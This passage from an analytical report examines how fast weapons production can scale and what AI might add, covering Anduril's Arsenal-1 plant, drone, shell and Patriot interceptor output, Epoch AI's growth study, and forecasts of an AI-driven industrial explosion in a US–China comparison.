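Anduril deliberately left robots off its Fury production line. John Malone, who runs the line and used to work at Tesla, told reporters that trying to automate everything had endangered the start of Model 3 production. In Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026), Malone argues that a company learns which steps to automate only after people have built the product by hand for a while. Hand assembly also makes the line easier to rearrange when the design changes.

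The plant instead relies on a simple aircraft design. The Fury has an aluminum airframe and a business-jet engine, and 94 percent of its components are commercially available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Arsenal-1 is therefore good evidence that a company can open a weapons plant and deliver a first aircraft within 18 months, but very weak evidence about what AI adds to a factory.

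Anduril is also moving into submarine parts. In October 2026 it announced a $3.7 billion shipyard in Maryland to build components for Virginia-class submarines, as part of a $6.6 billion investment with the Navy (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*).

### Chinese factories

Comparable public evidence on AI in Chinese missile plants and shipyards is lacking. FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) summarizes the Pentagon's findings on Chinese military AI, which concern drones and cyber operations. China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States, but the total does not show how many make weapons. Satellite photographs cannot show whether people or robots work inside a missile plant.

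China could well be ahead in this area, since its manufacturers have more experience with robots and its large shipyards can test new methods on steady commercial work. It could also struggle, as the United States does, to automate production of complicated weapons made in small numbers. Outsiders have almost no evidence to tell which is the case.

### Which routes the evidence covers

| Route | Main case | Time so far | Best evidence of a result |
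|---|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing weapons | TFL-1 guidance | 3 years from founding to mass use | Higher hit rates, from interviews and company claims |
| Better use of existing factories | ShipOS | 1 year since launch | Faster planning, but no sign of earlier ships |
| New factories | Arsenal-1 and Hadrian's Alabama plant | 18 months from announcement to first aircraft at Arsenal-1 | One aircraft, built mostly by hand |
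| New designs | The Navy's next attack submarine | First purchase planned for 2040 | None |

Only the software route has had a visible effect in combat, and it had the advantage of starting with a product that Ukraine was already making by the million. Sean Lavelle, a U.S. Navy engineering officer, recommends that the United States deliberately create the same advantage by building up its capacity to make drones even while their software is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lavelle argues that once AI makes intelligence plentiful, laboratories, test ranges and production lines will become the scarce resources. Drones bought early may be obsolete by the time the software improves, but flexible factories would keep their value longer than a stockpile.

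Having better AI also does not guarantee that an army will use it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider that American companies might lead in AI breakthroughs but the government might be slow to adopt them, while China might develop the same technology later and use it sooner. Even Ukraine, which had an urgent wartime reason to adopt AI, bought few AI-enhanced drones in 2024.

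New designs could eventually matter more than any of the other routes, because a much simpler way to build an interceptor, if AI found one, would remove bottlenecks that money and extra shifts cannot. This is untested so far. Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* describes the clearest example of official interest. It reports that the Navy is exploring AI-assisted design for its next attack submarine, which it plans to start buying in 2040. Even if AI finished the drawings years early, the Navy would still have to test the new equipment and then have the submarine built, and only two shipyards can build it.

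## How long each kind of weapon takes to scale, and what that means for AI

Ukraine builds drones in hundreds of workshops and Russia builds attack drones in a few large plants, yet drone output in both countries doubled about every ten months. American shell output took about three years to double. How fast output grows seems to depend more on the kind of weapon than on how a country organizes production. In the table, yearly growth is the factor by which output multiplies each year, so 2.0 means output doubles annually.

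| Weapon | Starting output | Yearly growth | Time to first delivery | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship (United States) | 246,000 tons in 2022–23 | 1.05 | About 3 years for a simple landing ship, 9 for the first Constellation frigate | Skilled workers, yard space, design changes |
| Patriot interceptor (United States) | About 650 a year | 1.3 (plan to 2030) | About 2.5 years from the start of the budget year | Rocket motors, seekers, small past orders |
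| 155 mm shell (United States) | 14,000 a month | 1.3 | No usable shell body from the new Texas plant after 40 months | Steel shell bodies, propellant |
| Low-cost missile (United States) | None | 5 (plan for 2027–28) | 7 to 19 months from the agreement (plan) | Untried factories, uncertain funding |
| One-way attack drone (Russia) | About 12,000 ordered in 2024 | 2.2 (if Russia meets its 2026 plan) | 13 months from first equipment to regular production | Imported engines and electronics |
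| FPV drone (Ukraine) | About 1.2 million in 2024 | 2.5 | Weeks for a modified model | Money, Chinese motors, pilots |

The low-cost missile has the highest growth rate and the weakest evidence, because no company has yet delivered one in quantity.

### Why drones scale faster than shells

Complexity explains why warship production takes the longest to scale and FPV drone production the least time. A warship contains thousands of systems that workers must fit into one hull, while an FPV drone has about half a dozen main parts. But complexity cannot explain why artillery shell production grew slowly, since shells are simpler than any drone.

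Shared civilian parts explain more of the difference in how quickly drone and shell production can grow. Ukrainian companies could buy FPV parts from factories that already made them for hobbyists, but only armies buy 155 mm shell bodies and howitzer propellant. Capacity to make them had shrunk to match peacetime orders, and the U.S. Army had to pay for nearly all of the expansion. The Iowa line that fills the shells dates from World War II (Chambers, 2026, *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa*).

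Interceptors have the same problem with special materials and parts. A Patriot needs a solid rocket motor and a seeker that no consumer product uses. The Pentagon has begun to deal directly with the makers of such parts instead of relying on the main contractor. *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (Oliverio, 2026) describes agreements that create a second source for Patriot rocket motors and expand production of the devices that keep them from igniting by accident. Lockheed Martin has also given Boeing a large contract to make more seekers (*Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*, Australian Defence Magazine, 2026). L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, received a $4.7 billion deal to help increase Patriot interceptor production (*L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, Giangreco, 2026).

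Expensive weapons cost far more to test. Ten tests use up $4,000 worth of drones at $400 each, but $40 million worth of Patriot missiles at $4 million each. Ukrainian units can also test a new drone in combat, whereas armies want to know that an interceptor works before they use it in combat.

Steady orders matter for every weapon in the table, as the contrast between the GMLRS rocket and the neglected Stinger showed. Pentagon officials told Oliverio they now want nearly 14,000 Patriot and THAAD interceptors over the long term. A target that large gives suppliers a reason to invest, provided Congress funds it every year.

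### Epoch AI's study of fast production growth

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the study by Denain and Rivière on how quickly robot production could grow. They estimated the effect of a sudden jump in demand by collecting cases in which a war had caused such a jump. The doubling times in the last column follow from their growth rates.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
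|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, World War II | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, World War II | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

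In the cases judged most comparable, the demand shock multiplied the yearly growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. With the same increase, output of established products such as drones and robotic arms would double every 10 to 16 months.

The World War II cases need some care because governments could then order car factories to make tanks, which no Western government has done since. Synthetic rubber shows the fastest growth in the table, yet the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, even with huge public funding. The shell figure looks too high as a guide to sustained American growth. If American output had grown by a factor of 1.7 every year, it would have risen from 14,000 shells a month to about 117,000 after four years, but it was only 36,000 in March 2026. European growth was faster, and the study's rate may mostly reflect the first years of the war, when factories could still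 add shifts.

The drone figure has the opposite problem. It has output growing by a factor of 1.32 a year, far below Ukraine's average of 2.2 for drones of all kinds between 2023 and 2025. The difference is probably due to the size of the world market. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, most of them not Ukrainian. If world output had been growing by a factor of 1.32 a year, it would have been about 9.2 million in 2023. Ukraine made 1.4 million more drones in 2024 than in 2023, which nearly tripled its output but would have raised the world total by only 15 percent. Although the study labels the case "FPV," the 1.32 figure fits all drones better, because it implies a doubling time of 30 months and the study gives 33 months for drones in general. Ukraine's rate is the better guide to how fast a country at war can expand from a small base.

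For most other products, the time needed to build or refit a factory sets the minimum delay. The fastest Chinese case in the study is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a factory could be built in 6 to 9 months in China with unlimited funding, although 10 to 12 is more usual, and they expect two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing American car plant is much faster than building a new one in the West, at 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

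Some recent weapons plants have taken less time than the Western estimate, and others more. Anduril delivered its first aircraft 18 months after announcing its Ohio plant. Chambers (2025) reports in *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* that by August 2025 the Army had hired a company to design and build a new shell-filling plant in Iowa, under a contract awarded without competition or a settled price. The plant broke ground 11 months later, in July 2026, which is longer than Tesla took to start producing cars in Shanghai.

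A refitted car plant could make drones or missile bodies. It would be much less suitable for making rocket motors or filling shells, because plants that handle explosives need blast walls and wide spaces between buildings.

The study's drone forecast assumes a huge increase in demand at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, the world could be making 100 million to 200 million drones a year without hitting especially hard limits. Denain and Rivière call 300 million to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible, and think a billion would be hard, mainly because of the number of propellers required. If current trends hold until the end of 2027, output will be about 26 million a year by then, so reaching 100 million to 200 million would mean doubling every 12 to 19 months. Ukraine's output doubled faster, but a slower pace seems reasonable for a much larger industry.

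These forecasts cover all drones, including toys and camera drones, but not warheads or pilots. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the factories.

### From a new design to 10,000 weapons

Few people have tried to estimate how long advanced AI would take to produce a particular weapon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody does this for any technology. It recommends choosing a specific product, stating what the AI can do, and working out the time or resources needed to make the product.

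Suppose an AI produces a better design today for each of three weapons, and the goal is to build 10,000 units. People and today's machines still do all the physical work. The table gives the delays in months.

| Delay | Kind | Small drone in Ukraine | Low-cost missile | Patriot-class interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the design for production and fixing faults | Design | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
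| Test flights | Physical | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Agreeing on a contract | Paperwork | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting behind earlier orders | Scheduling | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Getting tools and parts and building the first unit | Physical | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| Building the rest of the 10,000 | Physical | 2.5 | 31 | 60 |
| Total | | 5 | 62 | 126 |
| Physical delays alone | | 4 | 50 | 96 |

The drone figures assume an average Ukrainian maker with a capacity of 50,000 drones a year, which needs about two and a half months to build 10,000. If ten such companies shared the order, building would take about a week and the whole process would take less than three months.

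For the low-cost missile, the first two rows add up to 18 months, the time the LUCAS attack drone took to develop. The remaining 44 months run from the Pentagon's announcement of the agreements to the start of 2030, when it plans to have about 10,000 containerized missiles. Most of the companies involved have never built missiles in bulk, so the 62-month total could easily be too short.

The interceptor estimate uses CSIS's finding that the wait for a new missile grew from 24 to 36 months as orders piled up, which suggests that about 12 months of the wait is queueing. Building 10,000 interceptors would take five years at 2,000 a year, the rate Lockheed Martin hopes to reach by 2030 (Singsit (2026), in *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output*), and more than 15 years at the current 650 a year. The estimate also assumes two years for design work and testing, which is probably optimistic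 because changing one part of an existing missile can require years of new tests.

If AI removed every delay in design, paperwork and scheduling, it would cut the time needed to scale up production by about a fifth for the drone and the cheap missile, and by about a quarter for the interceptor, which would still take eight years.

AI would help more if it designed an interceptor that was easier to build. If the same plants could make 4,000 of them a year, that would save 30 months, as much as removing all the delays in design, paperwork and scheduling combined. Such a design would have to avoid the scarce seeker or use a simpler motor.

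Lockheed Martin is already attempting something like this without a breakthrough in AI. In July 2026 it announced a cheaper PAC-3, called the ACE, which is meant to cost less than half of the current missile's roughly $4 million (South China Morning Post, *Lockheed Martin launches cheaper Patriot missile as air defence demand surges*, 2026). The ACE's motor fires once instead of twice, and its warhead explodes near the target instead of hitting it directly (Sprenger, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, 2026). The trade-off is that the company intends it for relatively simple threats. In October, a Lockheed Martin executive told Sprenger that several countries wanted to build the ACE, but the company still had to set up a supply chain.

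Other companies are working on cheaper ways to stop ballistic missiles, and officials hoped to see some of them in combat by the end of 2026 (Livingstone 2026, *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway*). If one works, two years for design and testing may be too pessimistic an estimate. Even after a few successful launches, most of the delay in the table would remain, because building thousands takes the longest.

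Without a simpler design, a new interceptor might not reach 10,000 units sooner than the existing PAC-3. If PAC-3 capacity rises evenly from 650 a year to 2,000 in 2030 and stays there, Lockheed Martin will have made another 10,000 by about the start of 2033. That would take six years, compared with ten and a half for the new interceptor.

The United States loses much more time to paperwork on small drones than Ukraine does. The Pentagon holds drone competitions about every six months, so a new design might wait that long to enter. The companies chosen in the first round took more than five months to deliver 13,440 drones of several designs. A new American drone could therefore need close to a year to reach 10,000 units, and about half of that time would be spent waiting for a competition.

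The labels in the table are simplifications. Simulations can replace some test flights, and a second production line can shorten a physical delay if somebody pays for it. Some paperwork also depends on political decisions. An AI could quickly draft the munitions plan that Peck reports the Pentagon lacks, but Congress would still have to approve the funding.

### The forecasts of an industrial explosion

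The estimate above assumes human workers and ordinary growth. Neither assumption holds in several forecasts, in which AI first improves factory work and then runs robots that build more robots. As a result, the production rates in the last rows of the table would grow rapidly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the boldest military claims. It assumes that AI will soon far exceed human intelligence and that billions of automated scientists will then solve robotics. It argues that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner also expects the economy to grow by tens of percent a year.

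The millions of interceptors and billions of drones in the essay would take longer to build than its tone suggests. At 30 percent growth a year, output takes about 2.6 years to double. Even if drone output doubled every year from 16 million, it would take about six years to reach a billion a year. If interceptor production started at 2,000 a year and doubled annually, the total built would pass one million by the end of the ninth year. Aschenbrenner allows for "many frictions" and argues that new kinds of weapons would matter more than larger numbers of old ones.

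Davidson and Hadshar describe the process in stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Cameras and microphones would let it watch each worker and give advice in real time, and it would also reorganize whole factories. They estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run companies) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly tenfold

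The first factor comes from studies in which a company's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second is based on the finding that top companies are about three times as productive as the average company. The third is based on the assumption that many office workers move to manual work after AI takes over their jobs. According to a summary of the note, *The industrial explosion*, the tenfold increase could come within a few years.

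A weapons factory would probably run into equipment limits well before output rose tenfold. According to CSIS, existing tooling can produce at most 2,000 PAC-3 missiles a year, about three times recent output. Better workers could help a factory reach that limit sooner, but going from three times to ten would take more machines. Davidson and Hadshar could point out that the companies that make machine tools and rocket motors would improve as well, but the supply chain would still speed up only as fast as its slowest supplier. So far, AI planning software in American shipyards has greatly cut scheduling time without any clear effect on deliveries.

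In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time by comparing the value of what factories produce each year with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note misprints both as billions.) At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value in new equipment. Better management by AI would reduce this to a year or less. Their appendix concludes more cautiously that initial doubling times would be "on the order of a few years." The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

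Binder reaches a similar result with far more detailed data, starting from U.S. government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder adds the machines and buildings each industry needs, replaces all human labor with robots and computer chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In one version, with factories running day and night, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.71 a year, so it doubles in about one year (0.693 ÷ 0.71). The calculation assumes no new technology and reinvests everything beyond a fixed level of consumption.

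The first doubling takes much longer, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models this shift industry by industry and measures the economy's size by its energy output. Machinery output doubles within months, but energy output takes roughly four to five years under the most plausible assumptions. If half of all output goes to investment and new plants take six months to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

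Weapons production can expand before the whole economy doubles, because it uses a small share of the economy's steel and electricity and depends heavily on machinery, one of the first things to expand. But Binder's model gets its fast growth by putting nearly every new machine into building more machines. A country that wanted missiles in the second year would have to divert machine tools from growth, and would fall behind a rival that waited. The forecast therefore most favors a country that can go several years without a war.

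### Doubts about production and speed

Sean Lavelle, writing for the Modern War Institute, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, are often the hardest for machines. Lavelle argues that even a brilliant AI design could not be produced until someone retooled a production line, found the materials and hired skilled workers. Binder disagrees mainly about robots, arguing that an AI able to do every kind of office work could also control one, since people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled jobs since the 1940s. If Binder is right, the shortage of welders and machinists that has held back American shipyards and missile plants would eventually disappear.

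Lavelle's point about testing holds even with capable robots. Engineers would still need measurements from wind tunnels and firing ranges, and they would need to know how the enemy has adapted. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, a World War II fighter that succeeded only after pilots reported its poor performance at altitude and engineers fitted a different engine. More robots could build more test ranges, but nobody can simulate a countermeasure that the enemy hasn't thought of yet.

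Raw materials are a weaker objection. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argued that robot factories still need energy and materials, and that the prices of both would soar. Binder calculates that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large price increases would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

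Binder has a less complete answer for specialized parts. In the discussion under *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a reader suggested that chip factories could limit the whole expansion. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small share of the equipment required, but conceded that the model might not capture a bottleneck within a larger industry. Rocket propellant and missile seekers could be bottlenecks of this kind, and the shortage of steel shell bodies shows how much one small part of a supply chain can limit production.

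Showing that such growth is possible doesn't show that it will happen, and a post sharing Forethought's interview with Binder criticizes the analyses for revealing very little about likelihood. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unlikely, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. Permits and public opposition could still delay growth, and in a race between two countries a delay of a few years may decide the result.

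Other doubts concern war itself. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger accepts that a very capable AI might arrive and asks how much it would help. Opponents in war deliberately act unpredictably, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was brilliant, but it was also a gamble, because a quicker French response could have trapped the attacking army. AI could identify the best gamble, but it could still fail.

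Weisiger similarly argues that factories would matter more in an AI-driven war, at least until robots can build them. Each effective weapon attracts countermeasures, as Ukrainian drones attracted jamming and then nets, and firepower is now so great that no system lasts long near the front. An army that relied on AI-controlled drones would therefore have to replace them constantly, and its rate of resupply would limit what the AI could achieve.

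The strongest reply is that AI might make weapons much cheaper without robots. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that aerospace companies spend most of their money on office work, and forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Two space launch companies spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on producing and launching rockets.

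Those figures support a large saving, but not a tenfold one on their own. If AI made all research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may be worth only a few thousand. But young launch companies spend unusually heavily on research, so cutting research costs would save less on a missile line that has run for years.

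Lower costs would make larger orders affordable, though they would not make a rocket motor arrive sooner. Small orders were a major reason American missile output stayed low. If a Patriot missile cost $400,000 instead of $4 million, the same budget would buy ten times as many, and suppliers would have a much better reason to build new plants.

### What a lead in factories or in AI would be worth

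If the sceptics are right, China's lead in factories would keep most of its value, but it would matter mainly in a long war, since both countries would fight the first weeks with weapons they already had. After several months, the side that could replace its losses faster would gain an advantage that better software could only partly offset.

An American lead in AI would still help, but more with some weapons than others. Guidance software can multiply the hits from a given number of drones, but an interceptor that already hits 80 percent of the time has much less room to improve. Even so, raising that rate to 96 percent would let defenders fire one interceptor at each missile instead of two, with the same 4 percent of missiles getting through, so the stock would last twice as long. That improvement would be worth more to the United States in the next few years than any factory it could start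 building now, but nobody has shown that software alone can achieve it.

Under Binder's forecast, a long enough lead in AI becomes a lead in production. If automated output doubles every year in both countries, the head start the United States needs depends on how far behind it begins.

| Measure | China's starting lead | Head start needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Combat ships built, 2024–25 | 2.4 times | 1.3 years |
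| Factory robots in operation | 5.1 times | 2.4 years |
| Small drones (rough capacity estimates) | about 60 times | 5.9 years |
| Merchant ships, on the Navy's slide | 232 times | 7.9 years |

Robots are probably the best guide here, because an automated economy would start from its existing machines. The last two rows matter less than they seem to, since a country with plenty of robots could build drone plants quickly if it wanted them.

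A head start also gives much less of an advantage early on. When output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output, but during the first doubling, which takes 4.3 years, the same lead means only about 1.4 times. The lead may also be shorter than two years. In the interview with Horowitz and Joshi, Jordan Schneider took the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that followers in AI might be only about three months behind. With yearly doubling, a three-month lead would mean 19 percent more output.

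China could make up that much time through faster construction alone. If a new plant takes 9 months to build in China and 24 in the United States, a Chinese company could start 15 months later and finish at the same time. American companies could avoid much of this disadvantage by refitting car plants. Robot builders might eventually work equally fast everywhere, but the first automated factories would go up at today's speeds.

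Some people who expect an industrial explosion therefore think China could benefit most. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race for industrial dominance. Binder had no reliable Chinese data but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because China's economy uses more labor that machines could replace. Aschenbrenner also believes China can outbuild the United States, and warns that it could steal the most advanced AI models, which would immediately eliminate the American lead in AI and leave China with its industrial advantage.
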